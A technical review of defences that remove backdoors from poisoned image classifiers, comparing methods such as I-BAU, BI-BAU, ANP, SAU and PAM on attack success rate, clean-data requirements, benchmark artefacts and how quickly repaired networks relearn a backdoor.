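| Narcissus | 80.88 | 1.44 | 97.52 | 99.68 | 10.30 | 2.24 |

In Zhu and colleagues' results, I-BAU fails against three attacks and works reasonably well against five, although they write that it does poorly against most. Its average attack success rate (ASR) of 33.77% doesn't represent either group well. ANP's average ASR of 15.30% is mostly due to the Narcissus attack, without which it would be 3.6%.

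The comparison was repeated on Tiny ImageNet with the same eight attacks, and on road signs with a VGG19 network and every attack except Narcissus. Each cell gives average clean accuracy / average attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.91 / 99.64 | 47.20 / 99.35 | 96.66 / 86.80 |
| Neural Cleanse | 89.17 / 28.06 | 44.38 / 21.51 | 96.32 / 41.37 |
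| BTI-DBF | 85.12 / 16.83 | 41.15 / 1.40 | 97.15 / 6.91 |
| ANP | 85.81 / 15.30 | 44.85 / 37.23 | 95.99 / 12.06 |
| I-BAU | 86.78 / 33.77 | 37.00 / 46.45 | 95.61 / 39.93 |
| SAU | 83.82 / 9.96 | 37.84 / 21.96 | 94.88 / 12.10 |
| BI-BAU | 85.60 / 1.41 | 41.07 / 4.39 | 93.87 / 3.53 |

The Tiny ImageNet figures for BI-BAU are averages of its eight results, because the averages given in the paper, 39.78% and 1.90%, don't match those results. With the corrected figures, BTI-DBF has a lower average ASR than BI-BAU on Tiny ImageNet and almost the same clean accuracy. BI-BAU's lead is clearest on CIFAR-10, where its highest ASR was 4.10%, although its settings there depended on the type of attack.

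A repair can keep clean accuracy high because it changes the model too little to remove the backdoor. Against SIG on CIFAR-10, I-BAU kept 85.81% accuracy but left the backdoor almost intact. BI-BAU removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 88.81% to 78.29%. Averaging accuracy over all attacks therefore favours methods that fail against the difficult attacks.

None of these results include recovered accuracy, which matters especially for SAU, given how low it was in SAU's own test on road signs.

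### Why I-BAU failed

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures against SIG and Narcissus to overlap between backdoor and clean features. I-BAU's search does not favour the features that a clean-label trigger shares with its target class.

But overlap can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues say that Refool's features also overlap with clean ones, yet I-BAU lowered Refool's ASR to 12.30%. They also say that BTI-DBF fails against Narcissus because of overlap, with an ASR of 80.88%, but that figure is Neural Cleanse's. The ASR with BTI-DBF was 1.44%, so it removed Narcissus but not SIG. ANP removed SIG but not Narcissus.

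The failure against Blended is harder to explain, because Zhu and colleagues don't count it among the attacks with strong overlap. I-BAU had also removed a blended trigger in the original tests. On road signs, the attack's ASR after the repair was 5.01% in those tests and 68.48% in the retest. The retest used a larger network and about 2,000 clean pictures instead of 5,000. Either difference, or the number of rounds, could have contributed.

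The results also depend partly on chance. When Zhu and colleagues repeated some of their CIFAR-10 repairs for another experiment, the Blended trigger had an ASR of 82.60% after BTI-DBF, compared with 5.60% the first time. The backdoored network had the same clean accuracy and ASR before each repair. Using the second result would raise BTI-DBF's average ASR from 16.83% to about 26.5%. Small differences between averages in the retest are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

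### Poison ratio and settings

BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, covers 11,492 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, network and poison ratio. Most defences removed BadNets easily, but Blended was hard to remove on all four datasets. Defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images.

Poisoning more of the training data can make a backdoor easier to remove. For fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse, the attack success rate (ASR) after repair typically rose with the poison ratio at first and then fell sharply. All four methods retrain the network on clean pictures, and this retraining changes the network only if it still makes mistakes on them.

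Wu and colleagues checked this explanation with a clean-label attack. At a 5% poison ratio, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean set correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and hardly changed the neurons' responses. At a 10% ratio, the network classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed it much more, which also weakened the backdoor.

I-BAU and ANP worked fairly well at all five poison ratios, except against a few attacks. More poison still made the backdoor easier for ANP to find. In networks with a SIG backdoor, ANP removed 328 neurons at a 5% poison ratio and 466 at 10%. After repair, the poisoned images still formed a tight group in the features of the 5% network, but they had separated in those of the 10% network.

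In the retest, Zhu and colleagues used a 10% poison ratio for most attacks, but 2.5% for SIG and 0.05% for Narcissus, the two attacks that defeated the most methods. Their apparent strength may come partly from these low ratios, although clean-label attacks can't easily use high ones because they alter only pictures from the target class.

Results also depended on each method's settings. The pruning methods, including ANP, were very sensitive to how many neurons they removed. With NAD, matching the copy too closely reduced clean accuracy, while matching it too loosely left the Blended backdoor in place. I-BAU was less sensitive to the setting that Wu and colleagues varied.

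### What a repair costs a network without a backdoor

Papers usually present the drop in clean accuracy as a consequence of removing the backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested this in *TARE* by also running each repair on a twin network that had never been poisoned. They call the accuracy this twin loses the "tare", after the weight of an empty container, which is subtracted to find the weight of its contents.

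The twin has the same design, training schedule and random seed as the backdoored network. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poison ratio of zero, so the twins in the main test were trained on 50,000 pictures, ten of them poisoned. Xu and colleagues used a twin only if the trigger worked on fewer than 5% of test pictures. In a check with no poisoned pictures, the accuracy losses changed by at most 0.35 points.

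The main test used BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poison ratio and 11 seeds. Every method in the table lowered ASR to 5% or less in all 11 backdoored networks. Before the repairs, the twins were on average 2.06 points more accurate than the backdoored networks. The last column shows how much of that gap remained afterward.

| Repair | Points lost by the backdoored network | Points lost by the twin | Twin's lead afterwards |
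|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 2.94 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 3.83 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 6.07 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | 0.76 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | 0.21 |

I-BAU and SAU lower accuracy more in the twin, which has no backdoor, than in the backdoored network. Removing the backdoor therefore can't explain the 3.85-point loss reported for I-BAU. Most of the loss seems to come from unlearning perturbations that have nothing to do with the attacker. Fine-tuning, by contrast, barely lowers the twin's accuracy.

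Subtracting the twin's accuracy loss from the reported loss is misleading because the two networks started at different accuracies. The twins began at 93.71% and the backdoored networks at about 91.65%. After I-BAU, both were at about 88%, so the twins lost more accuracy. The subtraction therefore gives −1.85 points for I-BAU, as if removing the backdoor had improved the network.

The gap between the final accuracies may include damage that the poison did before the repair, so comparing only those accuracies doesn't solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues conclude that how much of the accuracy loss comes from removal can't be determined from the data. They recommend reporting the twin's loss alongside the usual figure, without correcting either number.

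The twin's loss is useful in itself to a defender who doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected cost of a repair is

(1 − p) · (twin's loss) + p · (backdoored network's loss)

With a 10% chance of a BadNets backdoor, I-BAU would cost 5.5 points on average and fine-tuning only 0.2.

Fine-tuning isn't necessarily the better choice, though, because BadNets is easy to remove. Xu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on four other attacks, including Blended and Refool, and only one of 69 repairs brought ASR down to 5%.

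For two of the methods, the twin's accuracy loss depended on how the defender uses them. Neural Cleanse repairs a network only if it detects a trigger, and it mistakenly detected one in 5 of the 11 BadNets twins. Those false alarms lowered accuracy by 2.71 points on average. For ANP, the benchmark sets the number of neurons to remove by measuring ASR on the test set, which requires the attacker's trigger. With a rule that doesn't use the trigger, the twin's accuracy loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

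The accuracy loss from I-BAU was also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the twin's loss ran from 3.99 to 7.42 points with I-BAU, compared with 2.31 to 3.08 with SAU. A single test of I-BAU may therefore give a misleading estimate of the loss.

### How a training schedule turned costs into gains

Some published repairs appear to make a backdoored network more accurate. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains to a setting in BackdoorBench.

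The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training so that the network can settle. For most attacks, BackdoorBench lowers it smoothly over 100 passes through the data. For WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack, it schedules the first cut after pass 100, when training has already ended. The original versions of these attacks trained for 600 to 1,000 passes, so the cuts took effect, but BackdoorBench shortened the training without moving the cuts earlier.

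The resulting networks have unusually low accuracy before any defence. Fine-tuning trains them further, which raises their accuracy whether or not they have a backdoor. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by swapping only the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table shows the results for the twins, with the accuracy loss averaged over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, and negative values indicating a gain.

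| Attack recipe | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before repair | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (original setting) | 91.50% | −1.84 points |
| WaNet | Falls smoothly | 94.18% | 0.78 points |
| BadNets | Falls smoothly (original setting) | 93.71% | 0.50 points |
| BadNets | Never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 points |

The apparent gain varies with the learning-rate schedule rather than the attack, and 131 of 132 results fit this pattern. When the learning rate fell as it should, the average gain for the backdoored WaNet networks shrank from 3.07 points to 0.25. The backdoor also became more reliable, and the attack succeeded in all 11 networks instead of 8.

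The schedule affects I-BAU differently. It lowered the accuracy of the original WaNet twins by only 0.23 points, compared with 5.70 for the BadNets twins. Testing it only on WaNet would have suggested that it barely reduces accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues had seen a similar gain, but theirs came from undoing the attack's damage. In one test, a strong attack reduced a network's clean accuracy from 84.60% to 73.41%, and I-BAU brought it back to 84.58%, roughly its original level.

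BackdoorBench's main score, the defence effectiveness rate (DER), hides such gains. The formula is

DER = ½ · [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1]

If accuracy rises, the second maximum is zero, so the score omits the gain. A repair that lowers ASR by 90 points scores 95 out of 100 whether accuracy stays the same or rises by 3 points, and 93.5 if accuracy falls by 3 points. On the public CIFAR-10 leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found that the formula omitted an accuracy gain in 13 of 15 results for the three affected attacks, but in none of the 25 results for five attacks with a normal schedule and healthy starting accuracy.

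The problem also affected two of the 48 papers that Xu and colleagues read, all of which cite BackdoorBench and propose defences against backdoors in trained networks. These two papers, which introduced the methods TSBD and CGD, relied on the affected networks to claim that their repairs did not reduce accuracy. The TSBD paper reports an average accuracy of 91.34% before repair and 91.70% after. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD on a WaNet twin, accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the original schedule but fell by 2.59 with the normal one. Under the same two schedules, CGD raised accuracy by 2.43 points and lowered it by 0.41, respectively.

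Defences against a single attack all start with the same network, so the schedule affects their ranking much less than it affects comparisons of accuracy loss across attacks or claims that a repair improves a network. Correcting the schedule for WaNet changed the order of only 3 of 28 pairs of defences, and the differences within those pairs were too small to be reliable.

### Why purifier scores aren't directly comparable

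SemPurify, an input purifier, averaged 86.29% clean accuracy and 1.19% ASR on CIFAR-10. These averages aren't directly comparable with BI-BAU's 85.60% and 1.41% because they come from different tests. SemPurify was tested against five attacks at a 5% poison ratio. None was a clean-label attack such as SIG or Narcissus, the two attacks on which the repair methods differ most clearly.

The accuracy lost with a purifier depends largely on how well its generative model suits the pictures, while the accuracy lost with a repair depends on the clean set and on how well the network was originally trained.

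An otherwise identical network that was never poisoned would help to interpret both kinds of loss, but the purifier tests didn't include one. A fair comparison would also run purifiers and repairs on the same backdoored networks and report recovered accuracy as well as attack success rate (ASR).

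## How much clean data is needed, and what else must hold?

In most tests of repair methods, the defender has a few thousand correctly labeled, unpoisoned images from the same source as the training data. A real defender may have fewer images, or some that are mislabeled, poisoned or from a different source. Some methods work much better than others in these cases.

### How many clean pictures?

Zeng and colleagues repaired a CIFAR-10 network using clean sets of three sizes. The trigger was a watermark from the TrojanNN attack. Before repair, the network had 84.92% clean accuracy and a 99.96% ASR. The table gives clean accuracy / ASR in per cent for I-BAU and four of the methods they compared it with.

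| Method | 2,500 pictures | 500 pictures | 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 78.39 / 6.53 | 78.24 / 25.66 | 84.10 / 99.92 |
| DeepInspect | 80.63 / 10.07 | 80.17 / 1.14 | 69.51 / 1.12 |
| Fine-pruning | 81.36 / 99.58 | 78.10 / 85.68 | 73.00 / 97.80 |
| NAD | 46.80 / 7.12 | 38.50 / 9.08 | 36.14 / 5.76 |
| I-BAU | 82.21 / 6.96 | 80.07 / 5.20 | 76.90 / 4.00 |

With 100 clean images, about ten per class, I-BAU still removed the backdoor, but the network's accuracy fell by eight points. DeepInspect also removed it, but accuracy fell by 15 points. Neural Cleanse preserved accuracy only because it left the network almost unchanged. For I-BAU, a larger clean set mainly protected accuracy and made little difference to ASR.

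That may not hold for other triggers. The TrojanNN watermark was one of the two triggers that I-BAU found most easily in the seven-trigger test. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (2022) reports that I-BAU gets worse as the clean set shrinks. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) shows that I-BAU's results also vary widely with the attack. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU left an ASR of 8.46% for BadNets, 32.30% for Blended, 89.68% for BppAttack and 0.28% for SIG, although SIG defeated it in the 2026 retest.

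Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration*, tried to repair CIFAR-10 networks with only ten pictures, one per class. Retraining on so few would overfit, so they remove suspicious filters instead. (A filter is a group of weights that responds to one kind of pattern.) Each filter gets the score

√(saliency / (correlation × activation)) × spectral norm

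Activation measures how strongly a filter responds to the clean pictures, and correlation measures how closely its responses follow those of other filters in the same layer. A filter that responds mainly to the trigger should be low on both. The spectral norm is the most that the filter can amplify a change in its input, and saliency measures how much the loss depends on the filter's weights. The method removes filters that score far above their layer's average.

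These are averages over four attacks with a 1% poison ratio:

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.40% | 99.94% |
| NAD | 73.79% | 52.79% |
| ANP | 78.67% | 50.24% |
| CLP | 87.49% | 6.51% |
| Hashemifar and colleagues | 89.08% | 2.40% |

CLP scores filters by their spectral norm alone, so it uses no pictures. The ten pictures therefore added 1.6 points of accuracy and removed another four points of ASR, a modest gain. The best cut-off for the score also differed between attacks, and a defender can't measure which is best without the attacker's trigger. The comparison didn't include I-BAU or SAU.

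### What happens when the clean set contains poison?

A few poisoned pictures in the clean set can ruin a repair. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), three of whom had also worked on I-BAU, tested this on road-sign networks with a BadNets backdoor and a clean set of 1,000 pictures. I-BAU lowered ASR from 97.4% to 12.58% with a pure clean set, but only to 81.82% when the set contained eight poisoned pictures. Neural Cleanse was less sensitive, but 30 poisoned pictures raised ASR after its repair from 18.83% to 62.67%.

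They suggest that I-BAU adds its perturbation to fewer pictures than Neural Cleanse does, so the poison outweighs the repair more easily. This doesn't fit I-BAU's own formula, which adds the perturbation to every picture. The labels offer a simpler explanation. I-BAU treats every label in the clean set as correct, so a stop sign with the yellow square and the label "speed limit" contributes

L(f(T(x) + δ), t)

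to the loss. This term is small only if the network still gives triggered pictures the target class, so these eight pictures train the network to keep its backdoor. Eight in 1,000 is also a higher share than the 0.5% poison ratio that was enough to plant a TrojanNN backdoor in the I-BAU tests.

Methods that use trusted pictures only for comparison seem more tolerant of contamination. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that compares suspect inputs with a trusted set. One version of the detector ranked a triggered picture as more suspicious than a clean one 98.4% of the time. This fell to 93.1% when 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger.

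Checking the clean set by eye is not enough. In the *META-SIFT* study, 48 people from data-labelling companies each inspected 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, a tenth of them poisoned. They missed 10.8% of the poisoned pictures when the attacker had changed both the picture and the label, and over 86% when the label was still correct. They also rejected 9.13% of the clean pictures. At the 10.8% rate, about 11 of the 829 pictures kept after inspection would be poisoned. This 1.3% is more than the 0.8% that made I-BAU fail.

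### Sifting clean pictures from a suspect dataset

META-SIFT, the method in that paper, selects a clean set automatically. It relies on the fact that a network trained only on clean examples predicts the labels of poisoned ones badly. The method therefore looks for the training subset B that gives the highest loss on everything outside it:

max_B Σ_(z not in B) L(θ*(B), z)

Here z is a picture with its label, and θ*(B) are the weights a network learns from B. If B contains only correctly labelled signs, a stop sign outside B that is labelled "speed limit" produces a high loss. B must contain at least half of the dataset, with the same number of pictures from each class.

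There are too many possible subsets to train a network on each one, so META-SIFT gives each picture a weight between 0 and 1. A small second network computes the weight from the picture's loss, and the two networks train together. META-SIFT repeats this training with several random seeds, computes weights for randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of each picture, and averages each picture's weights. It then selects the pictures with the highest averages in each class as the clean set.

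In all 12 tests on CIFAR-10, the 1,000 sifted pictures contained no poison. Five older ranking methods often did worse than random selection. On road signs, I-BAU with sifted clean sets lowered ASR to between 4.50% and 10.65% across five attacks. ASR stayed above 93% when I-BAU used pictures drawn at random from the poisoned data. The sifted sets did better than randomly chosen clean pictures against four of the five attacks, perhaps because sifting favours typical, easily recognised pictures. These tests measured only ASR, so they don't show how the repairs affected clean accuracy.

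META-SIFT assumes poisoned pictures are a minority in every class, so it couldn't help against the strongest Narcissus tests of PureGen, in which the attacker altered the entire target class. It also needs the training data, and it can reliably sift only about 5% of that data, too little to train an accurate network from scratch.

Later methods still need the suspect data. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) selects a few pictures per class by very strict rules, then uses them to find more. It assumes that poisoned pictures are a minority in each class. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP to separate clean pictures from poisoned ones. Repair methods succeeded in 35 cases when they used pictures sifted from the whole poisoned training set, about 50% more than with a known clean set of 5%. Sifting only a tenth of the poisoned data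 gave about the same results as the known clean set, so much of the improvement probably came from having more pictures.

### Does adding clean data always help?

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that diluting poisoned data with more clean pictures can make a backdoor stronger, so adding clean pictures may not help a defender who suspects some poison in the clean set.

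The researchers fine-tuned a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. After this training, the patch made the network label almost all new digits from 0 to 4 as 7, but only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised the second figure to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

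Without the clean 0s to 4s, the network has no way to tell whether the label 7 goes with the patch or with the shapes of those digits. The added pictures show the same shapes with other labels, which leaves only the patch. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Training uses n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples. The value q measures how closely the clean data matches the poison, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for data that matches except for the trigger. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the label with the ordinary content and with the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the strength is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated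 examples leaves it at 0.03.

This research concerns how a network learns a backdoor from mixed data, and nobody has yet tested the effect when repairing a network. Still, it means a defender can't assume that a contaminated clean set becomes safer as it grows. It gives no reason to avoid a pure clean set.

### When the clean pictures come from somewhere else

A defender who has no pictures from the original source might collect similar ones or generate them. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared such clean sets on CIFAR-10 networks with a BadNets backdoor. Each set was 5% of the size of the original training data. The table gives clean accuracy / ASR in per cent.

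| Clean set | Fine-tuning | ANP | NPD | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pictures held back from training | 88.72 / 1.90 | 89.03 / 1.28 | 87.85 / 0.20 | 86.79 / 0.68 |
| Pictures with altered brightness | 88.23 / 1.57 | 86.91 / 0.28 | 87.58 / 0.38 | 87.58 / 1.73 |
| Synthetic pictures | 86.19 / 3.23 | 88.44 / 0.46 | 87.30 / 1.00 | 88.50 / 0.42 |
| Shrunken ImageNet photographs | 76.42 / 1.67 | 82.74 / 0.00 | 84.33 / 0.11 | 79.87 / 0.78 |

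The backdoor disappeared in every case, but fine-tuning on the ImageNet photographs lowered accuracy by 12 points. NPD lowered it by only 3.5 points, probably because it trains one added layer and leaves the other weights unchanged. The study didn't include I-BAU, which changes all the weights and could be as sensitive as SAU.

Synthetic images worked well on CIFAR-10, where SAU did better with them than with real ones, but they failed on Tiny ImageNet. There, they were used with FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that also keeps the loss low at nearby weights. This lowered the ASR of a BadNets backdoor to 0.04%, but clean accuracy was only 15.39%, compared with an average of 47.20% for undefended networks in the 2026 retest.

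Wei and colleagues could recover much of this accuracy by adjusting the pictures before the repair. Their method, Guided Input Calibration, changes each pixel value by up to 0.1 so as to lower the backdoored network's loss on the correct label:

min L(f(g(x)), y), with every value of g(x) within 0.1 of x

Adjusting the pictures lowers the same loss that the search in adversarial unlearning raises. On Tiny ImageNet, this raised accuracy after the repair from 15.39% to 39.62%. In principle, it could also add something like the trigger to pictures of the target class, since the trigger makes the network more confident of that class. Wei and colleagues report no sign of this in the adjusted pictures, and ASR changed by less than two points in their BadNets tests.

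Clean pictures from the training set itself preserved accuracy best, but fine-tuning on them worked poorly against a Blended backdoor, probably because the network already classified them correctly.

The pictures may not need labels. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) trains a partly reset copy of the network to reproduce the original's outputs on unlabelled pictures, some from other sources. It worked against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and road signs with a negligible loss of accuracy. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* instead generates pictures from the backdoored network by model inversion and uses them to repair the network with I-BAU. The generation step looks for pictures whose labels stay the same when the picture or the network changes slightly, because these are more useful for repair. Some methods, including DeepInspect, still work better with real pictures.

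Purifiers depend on a match as well, as SampDetox showed when its diffusion model had learned from general photographs instead of faces.

### The size and form of the trigger

The defender has to choose I-BAU's size limit for perturbations without knowing the trigger. Zeng and colleagues tried limits of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20, and no limit at all, on road-sign networks with a TrojanNN watermark, averaging five runs for each setting. The repair worked well when the limit was larger than the watermark's ℓ2 norm of 8.739. Without a limit, pixel values only had to stay between 0 and 1, which allows a norm of up to 55 on a 32 × 32 colour image.

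Clean accuracy hardly depended on the limit, so they recommend a large one. But road signs are a favourable case, because I-BAU raised accuracy on them in every single-trigger test. On CIFAR-10, where I-BAU lowers the accuracy even of networks that were never poisoned, a large limit might reduce accuracy more.

Zeng and colleagues changed the settings from their main tests for WaNet, whose warped pictures don't fit I-BAU's additive formula. They set no limit on the size of the perturbation I-BAU searches for and used a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.1. They also used a different network, so the attack may not have been the reason for the lower rate.

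Two further tests used triggers that fit the formula even less well:

- **Replacing the whole picture.** The attacker replaced 20% of the pictures outside the target class with one cartoon cat and gave it the target label. Three rounds of I-BAU lowered ASR from 100% to 0%, and accuracy fell from 83.82% to 82.12%. But the test used only that one picture, so ASR could only be 0% or 100%.
- **Hiding the trigger during training.** The attacker added computed noise to the poisoned pictures instead of the visible trigger. The original attack reached an ASR of only 18.30%, so Zeng and colleagues allowed stronger noise, which raised it to 89.00%. I-BAU lowered this to 11.10% after 20 rounds and 0.23% after 90. The extra 70 rounds cost half a point of accuracy.

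I-BAU can therefore remove some triggers that its formula doesn't describe, although these tests don't show which ones it would miss.

A lower poison ratio also made the repair less complete. With the TrojanNN watermark on CIFAR-10, ASR after I-BAU was 3.42% at a 20% poison ratio, 9.78% at 5% and 13.08% at 0.5%. At the same ratios, ASR was 0.82%, 6.34% and 28.60% after NAD, and 6.02%, 5.58% and 12.90% after Neural Cleanse. Clean accuracy after I-BAU stayed between 83% and 85%.

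### What each method assumes

Purifiers also require a diffusion model that no one has tampered with. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* that a tampered model can fail to protect the classifier while still handling ordinary pictures normally.

| Method | What the defender needs | Main assumption about the attack |
|---|---|---|
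| SampDetox | A trusted diffusion model trained on similar pictures | The trigger doesn't look like ordinary content |
| SemPurify | A trusted image tagger and image generator | The trigger doesn't also mislead the tagger |
| PureGen | The training data and a generative model | The labels are correct and the trigger is faint |
| DataElixir | The training data and a diffusion model that hasn't learned the trigger | Most classes aren't targets |
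| META-SIFT | The training data | Poison is a minority in every class |
| Neural Cleanse | The network and a pure clean set | The trigger is a fairly small pasted pattern, with few target classes |
| MESA | The network, clean pictures, and the trigger's size and how the attacker applies it | A pasted pattern activates the backdoor |
| BTI-DBF | The network and a clean set | The backdoor uses different features from ordinary classification |
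| I-BAU | The network and a pure, labelled clean set | One added perturbation within the size limit can act like the trigger |
| SAU | The network and a labelled clean set | Small changes, different for each picture, can act like the trigger |
| BI-BAU | The network, a labelled clean set and settings that suit the attack | The backdoor doesn't overlap too much with ordinary features |

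## Does a low attack success rate mean the backdoor is gone?

A repair can lower the attack success rate (ASR) to zero in different ways. Suppose some of a network's neurons detect the yellow square and send a strong signal to the label "speed limit". One repair might destroy this detector, while another only weakens the signal. The second repair leaves a residual backdoor. A little more training could restore the strong signal, and some other pattern might still produce it.

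### How quickly does a repaired network relearn the backdoor?

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They briefly retrained repaired CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 pictures, a step they call retuning. Between one and ten of the pictures, depending on the attack, carried the trigger and the target label. The number had to be small because ten BadNets examples were enough to start teaching the backdoor even to a never-poisoned network, which would make it hard to tell whether a repaired network had kept traces of the backdoor or was learning it anew.

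The comparison also included an ideal repair, in which the defender knows the real trigger and retrains the network to give the true label even when the trigger is present. The table gives ASR averaged over four attacks: BadNets, Blended, ISSBA and a clean-label attack.

| Network | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.72% | 2.73% |
| Ideal repair | 1.34% | 2.22% |
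| PAM | 2.24% | 4.55% |
| ANP | 1.48% | 83.90% |
| FT-SAM | 3.02% | 87.26% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.55% | 92.09% |
| I-BAU | 2.88% | 98.32% |

After I-BAU, the trigger almost never worked, but retuning the networks on a handful of examples restored the backdoor. The same examples had almost no effect on a never-poisoned network, so the I-BAU networks must have kept something that made the backdoor easy to relearn. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor's return, because clean accuracy rose slightly during retuning for all four attacks.

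A low score in this test is harder to interpret, because a network can resist retuning if it was trained against the trigger as well as if it has no backdoor. With the Blended trigger, retuning raised ASR to 8.12% in the never-poisoned network but only to 4.93% after the ideal repair. The ideal repair had trained its network to ignore that trigger, which probably made relearning harder.

### Why relearning is fast, and how PAM slows it

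Min and colleagues explain the difference by how far each repair moves the weights. They mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

The mixture is the backdoored network at t = 0 and the repaired network at t = 1. With the ideal repair, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other repairs, ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than about half.

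On this account, ordinary repairs stop too early. They move the weights just far enough for the trigger to fail. The loss is then small, so further training changes the weights little, and retuning only has to move them a short way back to restore the backdoor.

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), their remedy, makes the repair continue. It computes the loss at a point between the current weights W and the backdoored ones:

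min_W average of L(f(W + ρ · (W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖; x), y)

The average covers clean pictures and pictures with triggers that BTI-DBF has reconstructed, all with their true labels. Each update has three steps:

1. Move a distance ρ from W towards W₀.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Apply this gradient to W itself.

Suppose a network has a single weight W, its backdoored value is 0, and the trigger works whenever W is below 4. Ordinary training would stop just above 4. If ρ is 1, PAM computes the loss at W − 1, so training continues until W is just above 5. Retuning would then have to move W by more than 1 to restore the backdoor.

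PAM and BTI-DBF use the same kind of reconstructed triggers, but ASR after retuning was 4.55% for PAM and 92.09% for BTI-DBF. This supports the explanation, although retuning may not follow a straight line between two sets of weights. PAM lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Its results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where ASR after retuning averaged 7.48%, even though the paper's text reports an average below 4.5% on all three datasets.

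A larger ρ increases resistance but lowers accuracy. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.9 for the other two. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose ρ this way. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%, and they found that results changed little once ρ exceeded 0.3.

### The 2026 retest

Zhu and colleagues retuned CIFAR-10 networks that had been backdoored and then repaired, covering ten attacks. These included SIG, Narcissus and two adaptive attacks that give some triggered training pictures their true labels, which makes the backdoor harder to separate from ordinary features. The BI-BAU row is for the version that isn't given the target class.

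| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal repair | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% |
| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% |
| ANP | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91% | 25.49% | 68.33% |
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% |

SAU has the lowest ASR of the four older methods before retuning and the highest afterwards. Its repair loss doesn't require the model to predict the correct label, so it may suppress the target class while leaving much of the backdoor in place. Some of the other high ASRs after retuning are not due to relearning. BTI-DBF, for example, had not suppressed the Blended and SIG triggers even before retuning.

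BI-BAU's average is close to the ideal repair's partly by coincidence. Most of the ideal repair's 10.04% comes from Refool, at 70.80%, and ISSBA, at 26.10%. Its average over the other eight attacks is 0.4%, compared with 13.3% for BI-BAU. It is unclear why the ideal repair did so badly against Refool. The results table doesn't include a never-poisoned network, which would show whether networks simply learn Refool quickly.

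The gap is much larger on Tiny ImageNet, where ASR after retuning averaged 31.91% for BI-BAU and 4.24% for the ideal repair. In the model repaired with BI-BAU, retuning restored the SIG backdoor almost completely, to an ASR of 96.72%.

Still, BI-BAU's extra terms, which target the backdoor, help on CIFAR-10. In a test with four attacks, networks that had undergone ordinary adversarial training relearned the backdoor, reaching an attack success rate of 65.67%. Adding the extra terms lowered this to 6.82%.

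The two studies disagree sharply about individual methods. Both retuned ResNet-18s with a BadNets backdoor, planted at a 10% poison ratio, and both used five triggered pictures:

| Repair | ASR after retuning, Min and colleagues | ASR after retuning, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 100% | 3.60% |
| PAM | 1.47% | 58.10% |

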